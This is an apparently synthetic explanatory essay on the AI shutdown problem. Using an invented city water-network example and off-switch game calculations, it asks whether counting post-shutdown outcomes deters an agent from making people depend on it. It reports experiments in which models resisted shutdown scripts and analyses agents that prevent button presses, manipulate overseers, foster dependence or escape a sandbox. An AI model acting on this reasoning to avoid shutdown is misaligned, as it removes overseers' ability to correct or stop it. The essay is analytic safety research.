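# Whether counting what happens after shutdown deters an AI agent from making people depend on it

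## Shutdown, human dependence and what an agent's utility counts

The shutdown problem in AI safety is the problem of designing an artificial agent that people can switch off when they want to and that does useful work until then. An agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, for example by controlling a robot arm or a web browser. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues framed the problem as part of the wider aim of building an AI system that tolerates or even assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. An agent might tamper with its own off-switch, but it can also become hard to switch off because people have come to rely on it. In that case, it matters whether the agent's goals cover only the time before its shutdown or also the time after.

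*The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives a leading formulation of the problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently.

Existing game-playing programs already meet the first part. Thornley gives the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which does not know that people could switch it off and has no way to stop them, so its shutdown depends only on what people want. The second part becomes difficult when an agent knows about the button and can act on that knowledge. Such an agent might disable the switch, make threats or promises, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power supply. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent needs no survival instinct to do this, because it will do worse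 at almost any objective once it has stopped running. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that an agent that heads straight for its own shutdown is fairly safe, but such an agent does no work, which is a reason to forbid agents from causing their own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this clause because he does not assume that anyone should object to an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He also replaces the shutdown button with a more general shutdown request. The second change is the useful one here, because dependence affects whether people request shutdown without interfering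 with the button.

There is some evidence that current systems interfere with shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When instructed to comply, o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. A DeepMind team later told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions from one study of one task. The experiment is also of limited use for questions about dependence, because nobody in it relied on the models and so nobody had a reason to hesitate before stopping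 them.

### How dependence protects an agent

Dependence is a state in which people fare worse after an AI agent's shutdown because they relied on it, for example because their own skills lapsed. It includes only the loss they would have avoided by keeping up their own ability to do the work, not the loss of the agent's help itself.

Writers on AI risk have described for some years how dependence can make AI hard to shut down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares useful AIs with the internet, which has no simple off-switch, and adds that devoted users might fight attempts to turn them off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI with power grids instead, and describes how dependence can reinforce itself. Once AI-managed operations set the tempo, an organisation needs still more AI to keep pace. The pressure is greater for armed forces, since a country that removes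 AI from its military may be outmatched. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists dependence alongside better-known obstacles to shutdown, such as an AI that resists or has spread copies of itself. It warns that where AI has become part of power, communications and financial networks, people may be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilisation.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The off-switch still works, but the people in charge are reluctant to use it. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures all make an interruption less disruptive. Its test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice",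 which is much more demanding than a nominal right to withdraw it. The size of the effect remains unknown, and analogies with grids and the internet indicate its direction at best.

An agent that people depend on can satisfy the letter of Thornley's three parts. It shuts down if someone presses the button, doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it, and does its work competently, perhaps so competently that the people who used to do that work forget how. Its overseers are still less free to stop it than they were before people depended on it.

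*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a similar case. An agent that cares only about making paperclips builds its factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and proposes installing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This does not solve the problem of dependence, because a city that cannot run its water supply without an agent will hesitate to use any of them.

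The definitions therefore have to include the agent's purpose. Shutdown avoidance is any action an agent takes in order to prevent, delay or evade its shutdown. An agent avoids shutdown if it takes over people's work so that nobody will dare to stop it, but not if it does so because this is the efficient way to do the work, even if the takeover makes its shutdown less likely. The two cases may look alike from outside, which is one reason to examine what each agent is maximising.

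### What a utility function can leave out

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers represent how much the agent would risk for a better outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent's expected utility is the sum of the possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

These outcomes are trajectories. A trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent, which Thornley's framework formally defines as a sequence of world states and agent actions. He writes a trajectory as a list of utilities, one for each timestep, ending in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent gets 6 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third. Trajectory-length is the number of timesteps before shutdown, so this trajectory has length 2.

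In Thornley's example, an agent's utility is the total number of paperclips it makes. If it allows shutdown, it gets ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9 and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but will probably run longer. It then gets ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1 and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Since resisting has the higher expected utility, an agent that maximises expected utility resists.

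The lists of utilities end at shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* includes a condition that Thornley calls Pareto Indifference: if two trajectories have the same utility at every timestep and the button is pressed at the same moment in both, the agent is indifferent between them. If a city has clean water the year after shutdown in one trajectory and no running water in the other, the agent still has no preference as long as the listed utilities match. This simplification is reasonable in a paper about whether agents will leave a shutdown button alone, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the harm in question comes after shutdown.

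The aftermath is what happens in the world after the agent's shutdown. A truncated utility function scores events only up to the shutdown, as Thornley's lists do, while an aftermath-counting utility function also scores events after it. Neither name is standard. *Human Control*, a 2023 paper by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, formalizes an idea related to the second. In its model, the agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent responds, and its shutdown or failure to shut down affects a final utility. That utility can therefore include harm caused by the shutdown itself. However, it is the human's utility, used to judge the agent. Whether the agent's own utility should also count the effects of shutdown is a separate question.

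An agent that ignores what happens after shutdown has no reason to avoid leaving people helpless. Counting those outcomes could give it a reason not to make people depend on it, but the agent may instead decide to avoid shutdown so that the people who depend on it aren't harmed.

Whether dependence lowers an agent's own utility and whether the agent wants to avoid shutdown are separate questions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI shutdown as its primary goal, with useful work as a secondary objective in case that fails. Such an agent does not want to stay on, but a goal of shutdown alone gives it no reason to avoid harming others. The paper itself raises the possibility that the AI blows up the world to get shut down, or first launches other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. An agent at the other extreme cares a great deal about the people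 it would leave behind and resists shutdown for their sake.

Thorstad criticises the argument that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself. He notes that agents may also have goals, such as respect for human well-being, that could conflict with self-preservation. That seems right, but once people cannot manage without the agent, concern for their well-being can also give it a reason to preserve itself.

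### The water network

A small example makes it possible to ask both questions about different designs. The example does not come from any of the papers above, and all its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

An AI agent runs a city's water network for up to two periods. At the start it chooses either Keep or Absorb. Under Keep, it makes sure the human operators stay in practice, which takes some time and yields 9 units of utility a period. Under Absorb, it takes over all their work and lets their skills lapse, which is slightly more efficient and yields 10 units a period.

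The city may shut the agent down after period 1 (early shutdown) or after period 2 (late shutdown). After early shutdown, people run the network themselves in period 2. The result is worth 6 if the operators are in practice, since they manage fairly well, and −6 if their skills have lapsed, since they then do damage. After late shutdown, a planned replacement takes over, so the operators' skills no longer matter and the aftermath is worth 0. The overseers know roughly what to expect, so they go through with early shutdown half the time under Keep but only one time in ten under Absorb.

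| | Keep | Absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Utility per period while the agent runs | 9 | 10 |
| Aftermath of early shutdown | 6 | −6 |
| Aftermath of late shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of early shutdown | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of late shutdown | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Even under Keep, the city does better in period 2 with the agent (9) than without it (6). That 3-unit difference is the ordinary value of a useful machine. The 12-unit gap between an aftermath of 6 and an aftermath of −6 is what indicates dependence.

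Truncated utility counts only the periods in which the agent runs, so Keep is worth 9 if shutdown comes early and 9 + 9 = 18 if it comes late, while Absorb is worth 10 and 10 + 10 = 20. Counting the aftermath changes the early-shutdown totals to 9 + 6 = 15 for Keep and 10 − 6 = 4 for Absorb. The late-shutdown totals stay at 18 and 20 because the aftermath adds nothing to them.

| | Truncated, early shutdown | Truncated, late shutdown | Aftermath counted, early shutdown | Aftermath counted, late shutdown |
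|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Absorb | 10 | 20 | 4 | 20 |

This example simplifies in two ways. First, because a replacement is planned, dependence does harm only if the agent is shut down early. Without a replacement, people's lapsed skills would also cause harm after a late shutdown. Second, the numbers are the agent's own scores, and overseers who want to stop the agent because they suspect a fault may think its second period is worth much less than 9 or 10.

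Each column compares Keep with Absorb for a fixed shutdown time. (Only these comparisons matter to the agents Thornley proposes in his 2025 paper, which have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.) With truncated utility, Absorb scores higher in both columns, by 1 and by 2, so dependence doesn't reduce the agent's utility. With the aftermath counted, Absorb still scores 2 higher if shutdown comes late, but 11 lower if it comes early.

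The difference across a row is what the agent gains from being shut down late rather than early. With truncated utility, that gain is 9 under Keep and 10 under Absorb. Counting the aftermath lowers it to 3 under Keep and raises it to 16 under Absorb. So if the operators' skills have already lapsed, an agent that cares what happens to the city after shutdown has more to lose from early shutdown than one that does not.

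## An expected-utility maximiser with and without the aftermath

Suppose the agent running the water network chooses the option with the higher expected utility. All results for the network are calculations that do not appear in the published papers.

### Keep or Absorb

With truncated utility, Keep is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 18 = 13.5 and Absorb is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The agent chooses Absorb, which gives more utility whenever shutdown comes and makes a second period more likely.

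Counting the aftermath raises the expected utility of Keep to 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 18 = 16.5 and lowers that of Absorb only slightly, to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.4, so the agent still chooses Absorb. It counts the damage that unpractised operators would do, but expects them to take charge only one time in ten because the overseers also want to avoid that damage.

Absorb has a worse aftermath than Keep but makes early shutdown less likely. To isolate the effect of the worse aftermath, suppose that early shutdown had a probability of 0.5 under both options. Absorb would then be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, which is 4.5 less than Keep. Lowering the probability of early shutdown under Absorb from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 to its value, which is more than the 4.5 difference.

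If the probability of early shutdown were 0.5 under both options, the truncated agent would get 15 from Absorb and 13.5 from Keep, so efficiency alone is enough reason for it to take over the operators' work. The aftermath-counting agent takes over the work only because this makes the overseers reluctant to stop it. Counting the aftermath therefore doesn't change the agent's choice, but it gives the agent a worse reason for that choice, which is to avoid shutdown.

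Let *q* be the probability of early shutdown under Absorb, and leave the probability under Keep at 0.5. With the aftermath counted, Absorb is worth 4*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 16*q*. This is less than Keep's value of 16.5 only if *q* is greater than 3.5/16, or about 22 per cent. So the prospect of harm deters the agent from creating dependence only if people would remain fairly willing to shut it down once they depended on it.

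The threshold varies with the probability of early shutdown under Keep. If that probability is *p*, the threshold is (2 + 3*p*)/16, which rises from 12.5 per cent when *p* is 0 to about 31 per cent when *p* is 1. The overseers might also commit to a probability of shutdown that the agent's choice could not affect, such as by drawing lots. Any probability above 2/13, or about 15 per cent, would then make the agent choose Keep. But the agent would have to believe that the overseers would honour the draw, and they would have a strong reason to draw again if the lot called for shutdown while the city's operators were out of practice.

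Making dependence more harmful doesn't reliably deter the agent. If the chance of early shutdown is 10 per cent, the aftermath under Absorb would have to be worse than −25 for the agent to prefer Keep. At −30, it narrowly prefers Keep, by 16.5 to 16, but overseers facing such a bad aftermath will probably be more hesitant to shut it down. If that lowers the chance of early shutdown to 5 per cent, Absorb is worth 18 and the agent prefers it again.

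### What the agent would give up to stay on

The agent's stake is what it gains from being shut down late rather than early. Counting the aftermath lowers the stake from 9 to 3 under Keep, because practised operators would produce 6 of the 9 units that the agent would have produced in the second period. Under Absorb, it raises the stake from 10 to 16. Counting the aftermath therefore gives the agent less reason to avoid shutdown before people depend on it, but more reason once they do.

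The stake is the most the agent would give up to stay on if the overseers had already decided to shut it down. At the start, when early shutdown is only a possibility, the agent would give up at most the stake times the probability of early shutdown.

| Most the agent would give up to rule out early shutdown | Keep | Absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, at the start | 4.5 | 1 |
| Truncated, once the overseers have decided on shutdown | 9 | 10 |
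| Aftermath counted, at the start | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Aftermath counted, once the overseers have decided on shutdown | 3 | 16 |

At the start, the agent that counts the aftermath would give up about the same amount under either option, so a test then might not reveal that dependence matters. The difference appears when the overseers decide to shut the agent down despite the damage, which is presumably when they have the most serious reason to stop it.

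The 22 per cent condition also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its shutdown. Suppose again that early shutdown has a probability of 0.5 under both options, so that Keep has an expected utility of 16.5 and Absorb 12, but that the agent can rule out early shutdown by giving up 1 unit of utility. It then gets 18 − 1 = 17 by keeping the operators in practice and 20 − 1 = 19 by taking over their work. Dependence lowers this agent's utility only if early shutdown happens, so an agent that can prevent early shutdown with little loss of utility has little reason to avoid dependence, even if it cares about the aftermath.

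### From a preference to an action

Soares and colleagues showed that expected-utility maximisers often have an incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. Thornley extended this result to a wider class of agents and specified conditions under which the incentive leads to action.

His First Theorem concerns an agent that can do one of three things. If it chooses Leave, people have full control over the button, and the agent assigns some probability to their pressing it. Prevent lowers that probability and Cause raises it. These actions affect only the chance of a press, and have no effect on what follows if someone presses the button or if nobody does. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions. (A lottery, in these conditions, is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each.)

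- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep, and uses those predictions to work out what each present action would lead to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button, so two trajectories that differ only in this respect are equally good to it.
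- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

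Such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome in which the button remains unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses it. The third and fourth conditions ensure that the agent cares only about what follows, not about how it influenced the button. Its three actions then differ only in the probabilities they give the same two outcomes, so by Better Chances it picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

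Suppose the agent in the water network gets these three options at the end of period 1. If it counts the aftermath, it compares a late total of 18 with an early total of 15 when it has kept the operators in practice, and 20 with 4 when it hasn't. It prefers to stay on in both cases, so it chooses Prevent. The truncated agent does the same. Only the direction of the preference matters to the theorem, so a stake of 3 leads to the same action as a stake of 16. The theorem can also cover an agent that cares about the aftermath, because it doesn't require the agent's reasons to concern only its own running time.

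The earlier choice between Keep and Absorb falls outside the theorem, since Absorb changes the aftermath as well as the chance of shutdown.

The size of the stake matters when the agent must give something up to prevent shutdown. Thornley's Third Theorem links this sacrifice to patience. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second timestep to 50 at the first. It will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful. The proof uses lists of utilities that stop at shutdown, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that counts the aftermath. The table above gives the corresponding sacrifices for the water network.

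Developers could instead train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, so that it violates the third condition. Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent can avoid a press by hiding its behaviour, misleading people, making promises, enlisting other agents or creating a decoy button, and training against some of these methods may leave it free to find others. Letting operators' skills lapse would be particularly hard to train against, because it can look like good service. The aversion may also be too weak. A penalty of 5 for preventing shutdown would restrain the aftermath-counting agent under Keep, where its stake is 3, but not under Absorb, where its stake is 16.

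### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he objects that the agents Thornley describes may differ from the agents people would actually need to stop. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to dropping it, but prefers dropping it if its owner tells it to. The first preference is unconditional and the second is conditional on the request, and Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only the first kind. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may still prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to.

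He gives two reasons why a request might change the agent's preference. One is that people who ask an agent to stop may know of a danger it has missed, so the agent should treat the request as evidence that carrying on will end badly.

In the water network example, we can calculate how likely a fault must seem before the agent prefers shutdown. Suppose that a hidden fault would make the second period worth −100 instead of 9 under Keep or 10 under Absorb, and let *r* be the agent's probability of a fault after the request. If the agent counts the aftermath, carrying on under Keep is worth 9 − 109*r* and shutdown is worth 6, so it prefers shutdown when *r* is above 2.8 per cent. Under Absorb, carrying on is worth 10 − 110*r* and shutdown is worth −6, so the threshold is 14.5 per cent. The truncated agent values everything after shutdown at 0, so its thresholds are 8.3 per cent under Keep and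 9.1 per cent under Absorb. The agent that counts the aftermath is therefore easier to persuade than the truncated agent before people depend on it, but harder to persuade afterwards.

In Thorstad's favour, a shutdown request from people who depend on the agent may also be stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose faults occur 5 per cent of the time and the overseers request shutdown whenever there is one. Under Keep they request it half the time, so a request raises the probability of a fault to 0.05/0.5 = 10 per cent. Under Absorb they request it only a tenth of the time, so the probability rises to 50 per cent. Both figures are well above the aftermath-counting agent's thresholds, so it shuts down in either case.

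This depends on the overseers noticing faults and acting on them, which may be harder for people whose skills have lapsed. If they requested shutdown for only one fault in five under Absorb, but still requested it one time in ten overall, the probability of a fault given a request would be 10 per cent. That is below 14.5 per cent, so the agent would resist.

Thorstad's other reason is that an agent may care about respecting what people want. It might see nothing wrong with manipulating a button that nobody has mentioned, but object to doing so after a request. The third condition would then fail. In the example, the agent would have to assign defiance a disutility of more than 3 under Keep and more than 16 under Absorb. This is possible, but only 6 of the 16 units in favour of staying on once people's skills have lapsed come from concern for their welfare. The other 10 come from the second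 period's work.

Thorstad (2026) makes a more general version of this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. People who argue that AI agents will seek power often infer this from the claim that power would help with many goals. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline something that would serve one of them.

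An expected-utility maximiser already weighs all its goals in a single utility function, so whether the objection holds depends on what that function contains. Thorstad expects capable systems to have a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do, and the moral reason to refuse was obvious in this case. An agent that a city depends on may have moral reasons both to obey a shutdown request and to keep the water running.

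Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in the new situation, its reward for shutdown can be swapped with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The resulting function favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. When many such states are available, most candidate functions favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because modern systems generalise from experience. He expects a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake not to steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one.

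Whether an agent learns to count the aftermath also depends on how it generalises from its training. If every training episode and its rewards end at shutdown, the agent is never rewarded for what happens to people afterwards. It could still come to care about this from what it has learned elsewhere, but its developers couldn't assume it would.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that people can stop before an existential catastrophe. He thinks even people who reject the experimental case for this claim are unlikely to deny that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. A city that can't stop its water agent faces a much smaller problem, so he could be right about catastrophes even if dependence gives agents a reason to resist shutdown in cases like the city's.

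### When people would do better without the agent

So far the agent has always done better than the operators in period 2. Suppose practised operators would achieve 12, perhaps because they have bought better equipment, while the agent would still achieve 9. Under Keep, early shutdown is now worth 9 + 12 = 21 and late shutdown is worth 18, so the agent that counts the aftermath prefers early shutdown. Keep is worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 18 = 19.5, more than the 18.4 from Absorb, so the agent keeps the operators in practice. At the end of period 1 it would choose Cause and try to bring about its own shutdown.

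If the operators' skills had already lapsed and the city couldn't manage without the agent, the aftermath of shutdown would still be worth −6, and the agent would have a stake of 16 in staying on. It would therefore resist shutdown, although with the same values it would seek shutdown in a city that could manage without it.

Between these cases, the agent would be indifferent only if the operators would achieve exactly 9 under Keep. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such indifference is rare more generally, for agents that can rank any two prospects, including as equal, and that meet two of the earlier conditions, Option Set Independence and Transitivity. In his example, an agent could discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts when lives are equally long. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long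 one.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making an agent's own shutdown its only final goal. They would put barriers between the agent and its off-switch and remove them once it had done useful work. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe that the agent can open only by cracking cryptographic codes. The agent has to work for its shutdown unless it develops the dangerous ability to hack, in which case it opens the safe and turns itself off. They also think that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing, and that an agent with this goal is less likely to take endless precautions against failure, since it can't take any once it has shut down.

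In the water network, such an agent can protect people's skills without caring about them, even though it gives no weight to the supply or to the aftermath. If it wants only to be shut down early, and the overseers decide whether that happens, it chooses Keep, which gives a 50 per cent chance of early shutdown, compared with 10 per cent for Absorb. It also has a reason to avoid making people depend on it if the overseers have promised to shut it down in return for useful work, because people who can't manage without it have a reason to break that promise.

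Soares and colleagues warned that the agent might also try to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this could happen, for example if an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself turned off. They reply that the failure is safe, so developers can adjust the agent's environment and try again. For instance, developers could make misbehaviour lead to a slow shutdown, which first cuts the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing. That reply seems reasonable for an agent that draws animals, but shutdown is not safe when the agent runs a city's water supply and the operators have forgotten how to run it themselves.

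In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer describes how this could happen. An AI whose primary goal is to be shut down works inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with an off-switch just outside. The AI can't get out at first, so it pursues its secondary goal of being useful, and people come to depend on it heavily, possibly for their survival. Later it finds a way out and turns itself off.

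He thinks this could happen if escaping inherently takes a long time, so he recommends barriers that the AI will either overcome at once or never overcome. People might also be able to return to an earlier, less capable AI, provided the shutdown doesn't do too much damage before they can. Going back may not help if a change in the world made the escape possible. If one AI learned the way out from a widely publicised discovery, its predecessors could too.

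The overseers' reluctance made early shutdown rare under Absorb, but it doesn't protect the city here because the AI doesn't need their consent. If the AI counted the aftermath, the prospect of leaving early would give it a strong reason to keep the operators' skills up. But it cares first about shutdown and then about useful work, and it does more useful work per period under Absorb.

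## An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, like Thorstad, treat a shutdown request as evidence against continuing, and they built a game around this idea. The robot in the game tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, so it can have a reason not to disable its off-switch.

### The off-switch game

A robot considering one action moves first and has three choices: take the action without asking (for instance by disabling its off-switch), switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it proposes the action and waits while a human lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't.

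Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting without asking is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. If the robot defers to a rational human, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when the action is bad, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better unless the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. Even if the robot were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, deferring would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

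The human's decision also has to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning might trip the switch, the robot learns nothing about the action from being switched off, and it would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off.

### Adding a loss from shutdown

The value of 0 for being off is only a convention, because adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change anyone's choice. It stops being harmless when the robot's own earlier behaviour affects what shutdown is worth. Suppose people have come to depend on the robot, so that the aftermath of shutdown is worth −8. (This change to the game, and the calculations that follow from it, are not in the published papers.)

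A rational human still stops a bad action, because −8 is better than −10. Deferring is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, while acting without asking is still worth 0.

If the aftermath is worth −12, a rational human lets the robot go ahead even when the action is bad, and so never presses the switch, though it works. Deferring is then worth 0, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for an answer.

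A robot that foresees all this has a reason not to make people depend on it. With a loss of 8, dependence lowers the best it can expect from 5 to 1, so it would create that dependence only if it gained more than 4 elsewhere, perhaps by working more efficiently. The deterrent is limited because the robot can always get 0 by acting without asking, so even an enormous shutdown loss can't lower the best it can expect by more than 5.

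Once people depend on the robot, it can no longer save those 4 units by behaving differently. Its decision then depends on the advantage of deferring over acting, which has fallen from 5 to 1. Like the expected-utility maximiser in the water network, the robot would lose more from shutdown after creating dependence than before.

If people don't depend on the robot, the action is either 10 better or 10 worse than shutdown. If they do, and shutdown causes a loss of 8, the action is either 18 better or 2 worse. The robot has learned nothing new about the action, but it behaves as if it had become more confident that acting is better than being switched off.

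The robot counts what happens after shutdown because it is trying to maximise the human's utility, which includes what happens to her then. If its own utility were truncated at shutdown, it would score shutdown at 0 even when the human lost 8. It would still expect 5 from deferring and would have no reason to avoid creating that much dependence. Only a loss above 10 would give it a reason, because the human would then stop using the switch and the robot would lose the benefit of her judgement. Truncation therefore preserves the robot's willingness to defer but removes most of its reason to keep shutdown harmless.

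### When people make mistakes

People sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't, or fail to press it when they should. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) represents this with a human who picks the worse of her two options with a fixed probability *e*.

Without dependence, a good action proposed to this human is worth 10(1 − *e*) on average and a bad one is worth −10*e*, so deferring is worth 5 − 10*e*. With a loss of 8, a good action is worth 10(1 − *e*) − 8*e* and a bad one is worth −8(1 − *e*) − 10*e*, so deferring is worth 1 − 10*e*.

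| Loss from shutdown | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Defer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 − 10*e* | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | −8 | 1 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 12 | 0 | −12 | −12*e* | any error at all |

The 50 per cent threshold is unsurprising, since a human who is wrong half the time does no better than chance. With a loss of 8, she has to be right more than nine times in ten, because stopping a bad action now saves only 2, which makes her correct decisions worth less. Her mistakes are as harmful on average as before: wrongly stopping a good action loses 18 instead of 10, but wrongly allowing a bad one loses only 2.

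Mistakes also weaken the deterrent against creating dependence. If the human is wrong 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 3 to the robot without dependence. With dependence and a loss of 8, the robot would stop deferring and get 0 by acting. Dependence therefore lowers its payoff by 3, compared with 4 when the human makes no mistakes.

Dependence may also change *e*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. People whose skills have lapsed are more capable than a toddler, but they may be worse at noticing faults than they used to be. Dependence could therefore raise their error rate while lowering the error rate at which the robot stops deferring.

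A fixed error rate is a crude assumption. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that it amounts to treating an irrational human as someone trying to minimise her own utility. They prefer models in which she makes mistakes mainly when her options are close in value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used such a model, in which the probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)). A larger β means more mistakes.

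Replacing *U* with the difference between the action and shutdown makes the effect of dependence smaller. Without dependence, deferring is worthwhile in the example however large β is. If shutdown causes a loss of 8, deferring stops being worthwhile when β reaches about 6.7. At that β, the same human would make mistakes about 18 per cent of the time if nobody depended on the robot, so the threshold falls from 50 to 18 per cent instead of from 50 to 10. With dependence, she would let a bad action through about 43 per cent of the time, because its value of −10 is too close to shutdown's −8 for her to distinguish them reliably.

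Designers might compensate by making the robot less sure of itself. If the action were worth +20 or −20 and shutdown caused a loss of 8, deferring would be worth 6 − 20*e*, so it would be worthwhile up to an error rate (*e*) of 30 per cent. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value. The robot must also consider it possible that acting would turn out worse than shutdown, and as dependence grows, fewer outcomes are worse than shutdown.

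### Whether the robot defers or only listens

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent that is unsure what people want won't necessarily defer to them. In his example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

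Dependence can produce the same threshold, so that a confident robot defers only to people who almost never err. Suppose the robot in the ±10 example is 90 per cent sure that its action is good. Without dependence, it defers as long as the human errs less than 10 per cent of the time. If people depend on the robot and switching it off causes a loss of 8, the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent.

Neth also distinguishes a robot that defers, and so is bound by the human's answer, from one that only learns the answer and can ignore it. Suppose the robot in the ±10 example again starts with even odds that the action is good, and the human errs 20 per cent of the time. After she says no, the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the action is good, which makes acting worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. Without dependence, being off is worth 0, so the robot prefers to be off. If dependence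 means that shutdown causes a loss of 8, being off is worth −8, so the robot prefers to act even though it thinks she is probably right about the action.

The robot's behavior therefore depends on whether the human's decision takes effect automatically. If it does, the robot has to choose beforehand whether to let her decide. If the robot still has a choice after hearing her decision, it may always ask and sometimes go ahead even when she has said no.

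Neth also argues that some agents wouldn't value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. But an agent that gives special weight to worst cases may avoid information because it could be misleading. And exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent can't be certain of doing it.

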